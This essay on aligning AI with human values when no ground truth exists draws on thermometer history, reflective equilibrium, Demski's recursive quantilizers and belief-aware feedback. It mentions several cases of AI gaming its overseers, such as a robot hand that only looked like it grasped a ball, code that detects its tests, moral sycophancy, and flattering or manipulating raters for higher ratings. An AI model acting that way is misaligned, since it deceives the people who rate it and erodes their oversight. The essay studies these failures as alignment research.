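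In the experiments, Canavan and colleagues could detect the failures because they had correct labels for comparison. They warn that without such labels, a method can fail unnoticed until it causes serious harm. For values, a developer could fall back on judgements that hardly anyone disputes, such as that being scalded is bad. But people have given up some judgements they were once just as sure of, so if the method contradicted an undisputed judgement, the developer would need some way to tell which was wrong.

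## Learning from starting points that can be revised

One way to handle such a conflict is to trust the undisputed judgements at first, but let later evidence overrule any of them. This is a middle position between strict foundationalism and pure coherentism, and philosophers have developed it in at least two ways.

*Moderate foundationalism* holds that some beliefs are justified without support from other beliefs, but can still be wrong and can lose their justification given strong evidence against them. Someone who sees water running down her window is justified in believing that it is raining, until she notices her neighbour with a hose. A pure coherentist would give how the window looks no weight of its own, while a weak foundationalist would give it some weight, but not enough to justify the belief by itself.

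Susan Haack's *foundherentism*, set out in *Evidence and Inquiry* (1993), combines elements of foundationalism and coherentism. Experience helps to justify beliefs, but no belief has to be justified by experience alone. Haack compares evidence to a crossword, in which the clues are like experience and the completed entries are like a person's other beliefs. If the clue is "bird" and the answer has five letters, it could be "robin", "eagle" or "goose". A crossing word that makes the second letter O rules out "eagle", unless the crossing word is wrong. Pure coherentism would be like a crossword without clues, where any grid of interlocking words would be acceptable.

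Agreement among signals counts as evidence only if each signal has some credibility of its own, and both views give signals that credibility. On either view, a developer could believe the student's report that the blunt reply hurt, then discount it after learning that she says this about every reply. But neither view provides a way to correct a signal when there is no known value to check it against. Thermometer makers faced the same problem and largely solved it.

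### Thermometers without known temperatures

The philosopher and historian Hasok Chang tells the story in *Inventing Temperature* (2004). A set of lecture slides on the book, NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, gives the problem in four steps:

1. We want to measure a quantity X, such as temperature.
2. We can't observe X directly, so we infer it from something we can observe, Y, such as the height of a column of mercury.
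3. The inference needs a law that relates X to Y.
4. We can't test that law by experiment, because we would have to know X already.

If X is how good a reply was for the student and Y is her rating, the law in the third step is an interpretive assumption.

Thermometers filled with different liquids gave different readings. Makers could mark 0 where water freezes and 100 where it boils, and divide the space between evenly. But when a mercury thermometer made this way read 50, an alcohol one read 44 and a water one read 26.

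People first judged temperature by how hot things felt. They noticed that fluids expand when things feel hotter, and built *thermoscopes*, which show that one thing is hotter than another but give no numbers. They then used thermoscopes to correct the sensations that had led them to trust thermoscopes. Isaac (2019), in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, gives the example of caves, which are warmer in summer than in winter but feel warmer in winter. Chang calls this process *epistemic iteration*, in which each stage builds on an earlier one that people know to be imperfect, and can correct it. He compares it to seeing the scratches on his glasses with the help of those same glasses.

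In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to find the best liquid for thermometers by mixing hot and cold water in known proportions and calculating what the temperature should be. On his scale water boiled at 80, so an equal mixture of freezing and boiling water should have been at 40. Mercury came closest, at 38.6, while alcohol read 33.7 and water 19.2. But the calculation assumed that warming water by one degree takes the same amount of heat at every temperature. John Dalton's theory of heat implied that the mixtures were hotter than De Luc calculated, and René-Just Haüy's implied that they were colder. De Luc therefore needed to know which theory of heat was right to test his thermometers, but nobody could settle that without a good thermometer.

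### Regnault's test

In the 1840s the French physicist Henri Victor Regnault found a test for thermometers that needed hardly any theory. If a type of thermometer gives true temperatures, thermometers of that type must at least agree with each other in the same conditions. Regnault called this *comparability*. Mercury thermometers failed the test at high temperatures because their readings depended on the glass, as these figures in °C show.

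| Air thermometer | Mercury in crystal | Mercury in ordinary glass |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 150.40 | 149.80 |
| 250 | 253.00 | 250.05 |
| 350 | 360.50 | 354.00 |

The two mercury thermometers were 6.5 degrees apart at the top of the range. Regnault also compared air thermometers filled to different densities, and they stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340°C. He decided to use only air thermometers above 100°C.

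To reach this result, Regnault had used mercury thermometers to measure the temperature of air in thin tubes in his apparatus. This caused little error, because the tubes held little air and mercury is dependable at lower temperatures. People can therefore use an instrument to develop its replacement, provided its errors are small in that use.

Passing the test didn't prove that air thermometers were right. Regnault never established that air expands evenly with temperature, as the NYU slides point out. A thermometer he filled with a different gas read about 3 degrees lower than the air thermometer near 320°C. Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable* adds that he could always have varied one more condition, so he had to judge when the agreement was good enough. He was also lucky to get a clear result. If two types of thermometer had each passed the test but disagreed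 with each other, comparability couldn't have decided between them.

Annotators who all prefer longer replies would pass Regnault's test too. Evidence is stronger when methods that make different assumptions produce the same number. Isaac's example is Avogadro's constant, the number of particles in a standard amount of a substance. Jean Perrin calculated it from the random jiggling of tiny particles in a fluid. Robert Millikan treated such jiggling only as a source of error, but his measurements of the electron's charge, made with oil drops, gave a similar value.

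Chang and Isaac disagree about what such successes show. Chang thinks scientists have no separate access to the truth, so they can't judge progress by closeness to it and must rely on virtues such as consistency, precision and scope. Isaac replies that methods with different assumptions wouldn't keep converging on one precise number unless something stable in the world made them do so, even if our theory of what that thing is is wrong. Isaac's argument seems right for Avogadro's constant. If he is right, people can find out something objective without having a ground truth at the start. But the argument helps with human values only if different ways of measuring them also converge.

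### Where the comparison with values fails

The same circularity arises outside the study of values. Cupples, in *Measure Development and the Hermeneutic Task*, finds it in measures of both temperature and quality of life, since researchers have to relate what they can observe to something whose level they don't yet know. The two cases differ when researchers try to correct their first attempt.

Daniel Fahrenheit wanted to know the temperature of a mixture of two fluids, but the vessel he mixed them in warmed or cooled the mixture. Chang suggests starting with the vessel at a temperature halfway between those of the two fluids, measuring the mixture, and then repeating the experiment with the vessel at the measured temperature.

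Suppose that two cups of water at 20°C and one cup at 80°C would reach 40°C if the vessel had no effect, and that the vessel takes a quarter as much heat to warm as the water does. If the vessel starts at 50°C, the mixture comes to 42°C. Repeating the experiment with the vessel at 42°C gives 40.4°C, and repeating it with the vessel at 40.4°C gives 40.08°C. Each round removes four-fifths of the remaining error, without anyone needing to know in advance that the answer is 40°C.

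This works because the vessel has the same modest effect every time, and because the water would have had some definite temperature without it. These conditions may not hold when people are asked what they value. Suppose a developer guesses that the student likes gentle replies and gives her nothing else for a year. She may get so used to them that blunt replies become hard to bear. If the developer had guessed that she likes blunt replies, the student might have come to find gentle ones patronising. In both cases her later ratings would confirm the first guess, so the rounds would converge on whatever the developer had assumed. And if her preference is constructed, there may have been no settled answer before anyone asked.

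Her standards are also part of the measuring instrument. If her average rating rises from 6 to 8, the replies may have improved or she may have come to expect less. Regnault could put a different kind of glass into the same oven, but nobody can change the student's standards while keeping everything else about her the same.

Comparability also assumes what Chang calls the *principle of single value*, that a real physical property has only one value in a given situation. Chang thinks neither logic nor experience can prove this, but it is hard to imagine giving it up for the temperature of an oven. The principle is easier to doubt for values, since the student may want both comfort and advice on the same evening.

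The NYU slides illustrate epistemic iteration with Newton's method, which repeatedly corrects a guess about where a curve crosses zero. From a good first guess, the method usually converges on the answer, but from a bad one it may never converge. Nobody has proved that repeatedly correcting guesses about values will converge, or that people who start from different guesses will reach the same answer.

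### Reflective equilibrium

Philosophers use a similar kind of repeated correction in ethics. Nelson Goodman described it for logic in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). We accept a rule of inference because it fits the inferences we are willing to make, and we accept an inference because it fits our rules. We change a rule if it leads to an inference we can't accept, and we reject an inference if it breaks a rule we are unwilling to change. Goodman admitted that this is circular but thought the circularity was harmless.

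John Rawls applied the idea to justice in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) and called its end point *reflective equilibrium*. Brophy (2025), in *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, describes roughly this procedure:

1. Collect moral judgements and set aside those that people made in haste, under pressure or out of self-interest. The rest are *considered judgements*.
2. Look for principles that would explain them.
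3. Where a principle and a judgement conflict, revise whichever has less support.
4. Test both against background theories, such as theories from psychology or economics.
5. Continue until everything fits, and start again when something new comes up.

The fourth step makes the equilibrium *wide* rather than *narrow*. Norman Daniels, who drew this distinction, required the background theories to have support independent of the moral beliefs they are meant to test.

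Brophy gives an example from Rawls. It may sound plausible that whatever the majority wants is just, but this principle would allow a majority to suppress a minority's religion. People are more confident that this would be wrong than that the principle is right, so they revise the principle.

Considered judgements aren't foundations in the strict sense, because any of them may have to be given up. But they get some weight from the conditions in which people made them, before anyone checks whether they fit together. Brophy follows Daniels in calling the method coherentist, though this initial weight makes it look closer to weak or moderate foundationalism. A developer who used the method would have to decide which conditions are good for making judgements, and so whether the student's rating the next day deserves more weight than her choice just after she failed.

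### Whether the method launders prejudice

Richard Brandt and R. M. Hare objected that reflective equilibrium may only make people's prejudices consistent. The method filters out judgments people make when they are upset or stand to gain, but people can hold a prejudice calmly and with nothing to gain. If that prejudice also shapes the principles, the result will be coherent and still prejudiced.

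Defenders reply that the background theories are there to correct prejudices. Suppose a teacher in 1900 believes that left-handed children should learn to write with their right hands, because writing with the left will hold them back. Evidence about how left-handed children do at school can undermine that judgement, even if it fits the teacher's other views. This reply works when a prejudice depends on a factual claim. It works less well against someone who knows the facts about animal suffering but thinks that it doesn't matter. Psychology might explain how she came to think so, but we would also need a view about which causes make moral beliefs unreliable before we could conclude that her judgement is.

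The alternative systems objection to coherentism applies here too, since careful people who start from different judgements may arrive at different systems. Brophy answers that we can compare these systems as scientists compare theories, by how simple they are, how much they explain and how well they fit the evidence. But these criteria can conflict. A system with the single principle "maximise pleasure" is very simple, while one that also gives weight to promises and fairness fits most people's judgements better. Choosing between them requires deciding how much simplicity matters compared with fit.

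We should sometimes expect value learning to have several end points. If two people value different things, a good method should reach different conclusions about them. The harder case is one person who could reach either of two conclusions about what she values, depending on which examples she considered first. Neither conclusion would then be a better account of what she valued all along.

### Attempts with language models

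Developers sometimes train a language model with a *constitution*, a written set of principles that the model uses to criticise and revise its own answers. Brophy thinks that this resembles reflective equilibrium but usually lacks an essential part, because a convincing judgement about a case never changes a principle. People can rewrite the constitution before training the next model, and Brophy wants such revision to become part of the method.

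*Alignment with Reflect-Reasoning* (2026) makes the principles easier to replace. It trains models to reason about how to follow whatever principles they are given at the time of use. With principles not used in training, the trained models' answers won between 82.5 and 94.7 per cent of comparisons against answers from models that were only given the principles in their instructions. This is useful for people who already know which principles they want. But the training rewards conformity to the given principles, so it doesn't help people discover that one of their principles is mistaken.

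*The relationship between professional and general ethics in generative AI* (2026) draws a more general distinction between an optimiser, which looks for the best solution to an objective already specified, and people seeking reflective equilibrium, who may revise the objective. The same distinction applies to the work of Qiu and colleagues, who treat reflective equilibrium as a description of where coherence optimisation might end. Their method adjusts the answers to fit one another, but it doesn't change the pretrained model that measures how well they fit.

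*Justice After Identity* (2026) suggests that models could also help people to reflect by comparing principles, producing counterexamples and finding judgements that conflict. It also warns that a model may write a polished compromise where people still disagree, or resort to abstract principles that leave open whose interests should give way. If half of a town wants a park to be quiet and half wants concerts there, everyone can accept the principle "balance the needs of all residents", but it doesn't settle whether to allow the concerts.

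Recent tests give reasons for caution about letting models do the reflecting themselves. In *Incoherent by Design?*, Nokhiz and Ruwanpathirana (2026) translated models' moral answers into logical statements and found contradictions among the answers a model gave within a single school of thought, such as utilitarianism. Thinking longer may not fix this, since *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) found that explicit deliberation made verdicts only slightly more stable.

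Training can make verdicts steadier without making them better. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) rewarded a model for moral arguments that the model itself had scored. Before training, reversing the order of the options changed its verdict in 14.3 per cent of highly ambiguous cases, and afterwards in 6.6 per cent. But when the model was given each side's account of a conflict in turn, it still often agreed with whoever was giving the account. The rate of this *moral sycophancy* was 45.3 per cent before training and 44.0 per cent after it. Even if a model is decisive each time, telling each of two quarrelling flatmates that the other is to blame shows that it has not reached an equilibrium.

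Stable statements of value can mislead in a similar way. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) studied 54 runs in which models repeatedly modified themselves. Clarity, curiosity and honesty appeared among the stated values in most runs of every model, and no model adopted deception or power-seeking as a value. This is somewhat reassuring, but the paper notes that stable stated values don't guarantee matching behaviour. The models may also have agreed because their developers had trained them to talk in similar ways, in which case their agreement would be weak evidence of what reflection leads to.

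### Demski's "Learning Normativity"

In *Learning Normativity* (2020), Abram Demski asks what it would take for a machine to learn when every source of guidance may be wrong. Demski uses "normativity" to mean correct behaviour, in the sense of what people "should" do. The main example is language. Nearly every child learns to speak correctly from people who make mistakes, corrections that are sometimes wrong, and grammar rules that have exceptions. Children manage this even though nobody can write down all the rules and correct usage isn't simply whatever people say most often.

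Jérémy, who reviewed the essay with Adam Shimi and Joe Collman, objects that language has no single standard of correctness. Journalists and novelists follow different norms, for instance about how to treat facts. This makes language a weaker example of one ideal that everybody is trying to reach, but it may make it a better model of values, which also vary between people and situations.

Demski's first requirement is that the system treat no feedback as perfect. Probability theory allows this in principle, since a system can start with a prior and update on whatever evidence it gets. But the quality of the results depends on the prior, which in the student's case would have to include how likely she is to give an 8 to a reply that is bad for her.

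Feedback should also be *reinterpretable*. Suppose the system at first takes the student's ratings to measure how much a reply helped her, and then learns that she was rating politeness. It should be able to reinterpret all her earlier ratings as measures of politeness. Giving each rating less weight wouldn't be enough, because the system would still treat them as evidence of helpfulness.

A system that learns human values from ratings needs a rule for interpreting them, which it could learn from people's comments on its interpretations. But then it needs a rule for interpreting the comments. Each step helps but leaves a new rule to specify. Demski wants the system to learn the rules at every level together, so that lessons carry over from one level to another. For example, if it learns that people judge badly when they are exhausted, it should apply this both to their ratings and to their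 comments on how to interpret ratings.

The last requirement is feedback on the process, so that people can criticise how the system reached an answer as well as the answer itself. Demski thinks that some errors can't be corrected without it. For example, the system might consider one hypothesis that good replies help the student and she sometimes rates them wrongly, and another that a good reply is whatever she will rate highly. The second predicts her ratings better because it also predicts her mistakes, so more ratings will tend to support it. But it implies that manipulating her into giving high ratings would be fine. To rule it out, she needs to be able to tell the system that this is the wrong way to think about her ratings.

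Demski wants a system to learn from a user's objection what kind of hypothesis to avoid, because deleting bad hypotheses one at a time can make the system more confident in others with the same fault. Suppose it gives a probability of 0.4 to the hypothesis that a good reply is "one that helps her", 0.3 to "one she rates highly today" and 0.3 to "one she rates highly this week". If she rules out only "today", the other two probabilities have to add up to 1, so "this week" rises from 0.3 to about 0.43.

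In a follow-up, *Four Motivations for Learning Normativity*, Demski grants that a system can't avoid all assumptions, and aims instead to avoid assuming more than we intend. When we write a scoring rule, we usually mean it as a rough guide to which outcomes are good, but an optimiser will treat it as an exact definition.

### Recursive quantilizers

Demski sketches a design meant to meet these requirements. It uses a *quantilizer*, which chooses a fairly good option without looking for the best one. A quantilizer needs a value function that ranks options, a distribution of options that are probably safe, and a fraction. If the fraction is 10 per cent, it picks at random from the top-ranked 10 per cent of the distribution. Suppose that one in 1,000 options in the whole distribution would be a disaster. Even if the value function wrongly ranks every disaster at the top, the chance of picking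 one is 1 in 100, whereas a system that always took the top-ranked option would be certain to pick one.

The value function, the safe distribution and the fraction could all be wrong, so Demski has other quantilizers choose them:

1. Define a kind of package that contains an answer, a value function, a safe distribution and a fraction.
2. Draw three packages at random from a starting collection.
3. Run a quantilizer with the value function from one package, the safe distribution from another and the fraction from the third. The option it picks is a new package.
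4. Make many new packages in this way and use them as the next collection.
5. Repeat until another round no longer changes the mix of packages, then draw one and use its answer.

The final mix is a *stationary distribution*, and it plays a role similar to that of reflective equilibrium. Different starting collections can lead to different stationary distributions, including some that are useless or dangerous. The system is therefore uncertain about which starting collection is right, and it uses people's feedback to update the probability of each one. People can give feedback on an answer, a value function, or a way of choosing value functions.

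Demski admits that the design has two main shortcomings, apart from needing an enormous amount of computation. First, the system can't fully reinterpret feedback, because nothing it learns can alter the fixed rule that turns each piece of feedback into a change in the probabilities. Second, feedback doesn't reach the whole process. A harmful package in the starting collection could choose successors that look innocent but contain subtle flaws, then disappear from later rounds, so people who examined the final mix wouldn't find it. Demski considers defining the system's beliefs directly over stationary distributions, which would solve the second problem, but doesn't know how to find those distributions without running the risky process.

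The sequence *Pointing at Normativity* collects Demski's later posts on the subject. A second version of recursive quantilizers keeps all feedback in one pool. The system first interprets the pool naively, then repeatedly uses what it has learned to reinterpret the whole pool. Shah had argued that if the order of feedback matters in such systems, bad early feedback can lock in a bad outcome, but if it doesn't, the system can't get better at interpreting feedback over time. Demski's answer is to reread the pool, which treats early and late feedback equally and eventually applies the most sophisticated interpretation to all of it. But the first reading still influences where the process ends, and people have to decide when to stop it. In a review of the original essay, Jérémy similarly points out that nothing guarantees that all self-examining processes will reach the same conclusions.

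Demski later argued for *complete feedback*, which would let a trainer comment on any part of a system's beliefs, not only on its predictions or rewards. On this view, a system that learns only from rewards will always have some bad hypotheses that no reward can rule out. With complete feedback, the trainer can reject them but still has to recognise them as bad.

### Whether a good-enough rule would do

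Shah doubts that a system needs to learn at every level. People may not give good feedback about abstract questions, such as how to interpret comments about interpretation, because they often miss things that would be obvious in a concrete case. Shah also thinks the rule for interpreting feedback only has to be accurate enough to lead to good outcomes, and that a system with a decent idea of what being helpful means will probably be fine. Shah suspects the Boltzmann rule has succeeded mainly because it treats feedback as uncertain, rather than because it describes people well.

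Demski answers that the system should be able to use abstract feedback wherever people can give it, but needn't depend on getting it at every level. Demski agrees that the Boltzmann rule works fairly well for current systems, but expects it to lead a much more powerful system to badly wrong conclusions about what people value. Shah accepts this and says developers should update the rule as systems become more capable. Demski thinks developers would eventually want to automate these updates, as they automated the writing of scoring rules, and objects to "probably fine" as a standard of safety.

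Shah's position seems sensible for a system that recommends restaurants, where a developer can see what goes wrong and change the rule next month. It is riskier for a system that acts on a large scale or influences the people whose feedback it learns from. If the student has spent a year with a system that wrongly treated her as wanting comfort, her ratings may no longer show the developer that anything needs changing.

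## What treating a signal as ground truth assumes

A developer who kept training on the student's ratings after that year would be relying on several assumptions that are easy to mistake for one. To treat her ratings as ground truth is to assume that:

1. There is a fact about what she values.
2. That fact stays the same while the developer measures it.
3. The developer knows the rule that connects her ratings to the fact.
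4. Nothing else can overrule the ratings.

Each assumption can fail while others hold. For example, a rater might have settled values and still use the rating scale in a way the developer misunderstands.

Researchers rarely spell these assumptions out. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) read 94 papers on value alignment and found that 79 per cent neither define nor describe values. Even so, 90 per cent treat values as measurable, and 82 per cent use preferences as a stand-in for them. The 82 per cent figure partly results from how they chose the papers, all of which cite influential work that is mostly about learning from human feedback.

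They also report that 53 per cent of the papers treat values as static, but this figure is much less reliable. Two annotators reading the same paper agreed on that question only 51 per cent of the time, compared with 89 per cent for measurability. The scoring rules also let annotators count a paper as treating values as static just because it didn't explain how values change.

### Whether context shows that there is no fact

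One argument against the first assumption is that values depend so much on context that there is no fixed set for a machine to learn. Leaving a party early is usually fine, but not if it's your sister's hen party. Kindness is usually best in a quarrel, but sometimes people need blunt honesty. For any value on a list, someone can describe a situation in which it would be right to act against it. On this view, a machine should instead learn to pick the right value for each occasion.

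But if there is a right value for each occasion, there are facts about what to do on that occasion, and a machine could get them right or wrong. Water, for comparison, boils at 100°C at sea level and about 93°C at 2,000 metres, but it has a definite boiling point at each altitude. The examples show that a short list of values will go wrong somewhere, and that data from one context can mislead in another. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues similarly argue that annotators usually judge something narrow, such as how well a reply follows instructions, so a reward model based on their judgements is a poor guide to what would be good for someone overall.

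A better argument would show that, in one completely described situation, nothing makes either answer right. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues offer a possible case. Someone must choose between staying in a democracy, where she is at severe risk of poverty, and moving to a country that offers material security but no political freedom. She may neither prefer one option nor be indifferent between them. If she were indifferent, an extra £100 a year in one country should decide it, but it probably wouldn't.

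If she has no ranking, that is a fact about her, and a developer who makes her choose one option and treats her choice as ground truth will record a preference she doesn't have. The facts about values therefore seem to be complicated, because they depend on context, and sometimes incomplete, because a person may have no ranking to report.

### Models without a fixed target

At least three existing models could help a machine act well without assuming a fixed set of values. The first is Narens and Skyrms's account of how people, such as the flatmates Alice and Bob, settle on a common scale by convention. It explains how people reach agreement, but not whether what they agree on is good. For example, two people might agree to rob a bank if they could do it without getting caught.

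In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew considers a person whose values change. He proposes combining the values of her past, present and future selves, giving each self a weight. Suppose she is deciding how much of her income to save for retirement, and her three selves value the options as follows.

| | Past self | Present self | Future self | Average with equal weights | Average with half the weight on the future self |
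|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Save 15 per cent | 3 | 6 | 10 | 6.33 | 7.25 |
| Save 10 per cent | 7 | 9 | 4 | 6.67 | 6.00 |

The best option depends on the weights. Pettigrew gives no formula for them, but suggests that a past self should count for more if it made large sacrifices. If Tom spent his youth mastering the French horn, he should give that younger self some weight before he applies to study physics. A future self should count for more if it shares more of the present self's beliefs, hopes and values. One awkward consequence is that someone who expects to become cruel may have to give weight to her cruel future self now.

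The third model is Demski's recursive quantilizers, which keep revising their own standards in the light of feedback.

All three models still need facts about people or judgements from them. Narens and Skyrms assume that Alice can compare her own best and worst outcomes, and Pettigrew assumes that each self has definite values. Neither account relies on a further fact about how to combine those values. Demski's design needs people to supply the starting collections and the feedback.

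### Values that change during measurement

Pettigrew's problem arises because the second assumption is often false. Sometimes this does little harm. If someone takes a job she expected to love and finds it dull, a developer can treat her earlier enthusiasm as a mistake about what the job was like. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe ways to model this by estimating what people would want if they were better informed.

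But people also change what they value without correcting a mistake. Someone might practise an art form in order to come to appreciate it, or get used to a life with few options and stop wanting more. Her later preference in either case isn't just a better-informed version of the earlier one, so the developer can't use it to correct the earlier signal.

Something that changes can still be measured, as when parents measure a child's height every birthday. But if the system that learns from the signal also causes the change, it can score well by making people easier to please. Forbidding all such influence would also rule out acceptable kinds, such as a good teacher changing what students value. Telling acceptable influence from manipulation requires judging which ways of changing someone are legitimate, and Zhi-Xuan and colleagues think it is not obvious how to draw that line.

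### Learning values or defining them

Armstrong's essay *Learning values, or defining them?* compares two questions that nobody can settle for certain. The first is whether there is a teapot between the orbits of Earth and Mars. Nobody has searched well enough to be sure, but we think there is a definite answer, almost certainly no. The second is who won the 1986 World Cup match between Argentina and England. Argentina went through to the semi-finals, but Diego Maradona scored their first goal with his hand and the referee allowed it. More investigation wouldn't help here, because we already know everything relevant. The answer depends on whether "won" refers to the official result or to what should have happened under the rules.

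Researchers often say that people have a true reward function, R, and offer a procedure, P, for finding it. Armstrong thinks that in most cases they have described only P. If R is specified only as whatever P produces, then P defines the values it was supposed to discover.

A researcher who believes in R will respond to a bad outcome by trying to make P more accurate. Armstrong would rather ask, "is P a good definition of human values?" The official result is a good definition of victory for someone settling bets, but a poor one for someone who cares about fair play, because it ignores any foul the referee misses.

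Suppose a developer decides that the student values whatever she rates highest the next day. She then admits that she gave the blunt reply an 8 to seem tough. If the developer lowers the 8, he is treating the rating as evidence of something else. He can keep it if "values" just means next-day ratings in his system, but then he can't say he has discovered that she values bluntness.

A realist could reply that R may exist even though nobody has defined it. Armstrong answers that thinking about R would still be misleading, because it is very hard to make a procedure converge on something undefined. The history of thermometers suggests that this is too pessimistic, since people improved them for over a century before anyone had a satisfactory definition of temperature. But those people had an advantage that developers mostly lack, because an oven's temperature doesn't depend on which thermometer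 people believe. Realists can reasonably keep looking for R, but they need some comparable way to find out that P is wrong. Until they have one, Armstrong's advice seems better, since a developer can examine P today.

The realist is right, though, that anyone who asks whether P is a good definition needs some idea of what a bad one would leave out. People who reject the official result as a definition of victory already care about fairness. So answering Armstrong's question also requires value judgements, although it doesn't require a single true R behind them.

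### When nothing can overrule the signal

If "good" means highly rated, a system that gets high ratings has done well, however it got them. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) describes an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. People judged its performance from video, and sometimes gave positive feedback when the hand was only in front of the ball. If their feedback defines success, the hand succeeded in those cases. Hardly anyone would accept that, and the evaluators would presumably have changed their minds if they had seen the hand from the side. But a training process that uses only their feedback counts those attempts as successes.

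The same goes for flattering the student or making her dependent on the system, if either raises the ratings she gives. A developer who objects has to appeal to something besides the ratings, such as what the student would say if she knew what the system was doing. Her answer would be a reasonable check, but it shouldn't be treated as final either, since participants in the choice-blindness experiment sometimes defended replies they had rejected.

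Lang and Forré propose a way to discount feedback that rests on a false belief. They assume that an evaluator cares about certain features of what a system does, and that her score is the sum, over all the features, of

how strongly she believes the feature is present × how much she likes it.

The true value of what the system did is the same sum, computed over the features that are really there. Given what she believed, a learner can use her scores to work out how much she likes each feature, then apply those weights to the real features.

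They illustrate this with an evaluator who misses a security flaw in some code. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that working code is worth 2 points to her and a flaw subtracts 5. The learner knows about the 2 points but not the 5. She misses the flaw in a working program and gives it 2 points.

A learner that can detect the flaw and treats her score of 2 as accurate will conclude that flaws don't affect a program's value. A learner that also accounts for her missing the flaw will conclude that this score contains no information about flaws, so it can't rule out that they even raise a program's value. Now suppose she spots the flaw in a second working program and gives it −3. The first learner has two programs with the same features and different scores, and if it averages the scores, it concludes that a flaw lowers a program's value by 2.5. The second learner correctly concludes that a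 flaw lowers it by 5, and can use her second judgement to overrule her first, lowering the first program's score from 2 to −3.

This improves on treating every score as correct, but it requires knowing which features the evaluator cares about, which of them each program has, and what she believed when she gave each score. She must also notice every important kind of flaw at least sometimes. Lang and Forré point out that one could always write down a trivial model with a single feature called "goodness", but using it would require already knowing how good everything is. So their method is useful only if it is easier to find out what people believe than what they value. That is often plausible. For instance, a developer can ask a reviewer whether she noticed a bug without having a theory of good software.

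They also show that the learner doesn't need an exact copy of the evaluator's beliefs, as long as its own model is rich enough to represent them and her feedback is varied enough. They suggest building such a model from a large AI model, perhaps by telling it to think like a typical human evaluator, or by using an earlier version that might have the same blind spots. They call the idea speculative and haven't tested it.

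Even a perfect model of beliefs would correct only mistakes about what happened. If the student gave the blunt reply an 8 to seem tough, she had no false belief about the reply, so the method would treat the 8 as evidence of what she likes. The method still treats the weights behind the ratings as ground truth, though not the ratings themselves.

### The case for a fixed standard

The best defence of the ground-truth framing is that researchers need a standard, and other sciences also rely on imperfect ones. Doctors, for example, judge a new kind of scan against biopsies, although pathologists sometimes disagree about what a biopsy shows. A fixed set of ratings lets researchers compare new models with earlier ones and check other teams' results. Letting people overrule the ratings also has risks, because developers could discount the ones that make their own systems look bad.

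Giving a standard final authority also doesn't commit anyone to keeping it forever. From 1889 to 1960, a metal bar kept near Paris defined the metre. During that time, no measurement could show that the bar was the wrong length. But scientists could still decide that it was a poor standard for their purposes, and they replaced it with a definition based on the wavelength of light. A developer could likewise use ratings as a definition that works for now.

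An imperfect standard can also rank systems correctly. Suppose there are 100 yes-or-no questions and the answer key is wrong about 10 of them. One model answers 80 correctly and another answers 60. If the models' mistakes are unrelated to the errors in the key, they will score about 74 and 58, so the better model still scores higher.

But the ranking can reverse as models improve. A model that answers all 100 questions correctly scores 90, while one that reproduces every error in the key scores 100. The defence is strong while systems are clearly worse than the standard and make different mistakes from it. It gets weaker when developers train a system to match the standard, especially if they have no other way to notice the standard's errors. This is often the case with ratings used for RLHF, because the system learns to produce whatever the raters tend to prefer.

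Tasks with checkable answers make treating a signal as ground truth look more natural than it is. A proof checker can verify each step of a proof. The rules of chess define checkmate as winning, so nobody has to ask whether it is really good for the player who delivers it. Someone used to such tasks may expect advice to have checkable answers too.

Even programming only partly fits this picture. A program can pass all its tests by detecting that it is being tested. Programmers then call the tests bad, because they know what the program was meant to do. The student's developer has a less clear idea of what a reply to someone who has just failed an exam should do.

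### Alternatives to the framing

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would answer that question with their argument that an AI system should meet the standards appropriate to its role, which the people affected should negotiate. On this view, preferences are evidence about those standards, not the target itself. An annotator asked whether a reply is harmless can therefore be wrong, so the fourth assumption fails.

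In their example, developers ask users whether they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted stories, and most say yes. The developers can count these answers to measure enjoyment. But the same answers may not settle what the model should do, because copyright holders might deserve a veto.

The starting evidence here is people's judgements about what a good assistant, tutor or friend does. People know a lot about these roles, and that knowledge helps with the student, since a good tutor would probably be blunt and a good friend might wait until the morning. But she hasn't said which she wanted. People can also share a blind spot about a role. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues warn that if most annotators don't notice certain kinds of discrimination, counting their votes will build that discrimination into the system. They suggest giving more weight to the people most directly affected, who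 often know more about the harm. This sensible suggestion is still an interpretive assumption about whose judgement is better evidence.

In *Align AI to Our Aspirations, Not Our Flaws*, Kazeev and Phan (2026) worry that negotiation among people with bad values could end up endorsing those values. They propose training AI to be competent within limits set by accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, and adapting it to local values only where those limits allow. They would judge competence by results where possible, so a business plan would count as good if the business succeeded, whether or not the client liked reading it. An AI can't improve its score on this measure by flattering a rater.

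Kazeev and Phan recognise that this creates a new incentive to deceive. Patients who are too optimistic about a treatment may follow it more carefully and do better, so a system judged only on results would learn to lie to people for their own good. They therefore make honesty a limit that no good result can justify crossing. Someone also has to choose which results count. They base this choice on the user's goal, and accept that people can reasonably disagree about whether, say, education should aim at earnings, autonomy or civic cohesion.

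They also consider the objection that their limits reflect one culture's values. They grant that their defence comes from a particular tradition, but reply that accuracy is judged against reality and competence by results, whatever a population prefers. This is a good reply about how to check whether a system is accurate, but it doesn't show how much accuracy should matter when it conflicts with something else people want.

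Kazeev and Phan, for example, object to AI systems that would endorse the physical punishment of children where most people approve of it. But such punishment is lawful at home in more than 130 jurisdictions, so a rule against helping people break the law wouldn't exclude it there. Evidence that it harms children's development is a much better reason to reject it. That reason depends on the judgement that children's development matters more than their obedience. The judgement is correct, but it isn't a measurement. Kazeev and Phan say their limits express what people aspire to when they reflect, so their starting evidence includes people's considered statements about the AI they want. They trust these statements more than what people reward in the moment, much as someone might trust the student's rating over her choice.

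Smart and colleagues recommend learning from anthropology, which they say alignment researchers have ignored. They cite the anthropologist David Graeber, who suggested that value is how people represent the importance of their own actions to themselves, in a form their society recognises. A researcher taking this approach would ask what failing an exam means in the student's family, and whether she hears bluntness from a teacher as contempt or respect. The answers might explain her rating of 8 better than many more ratings would.

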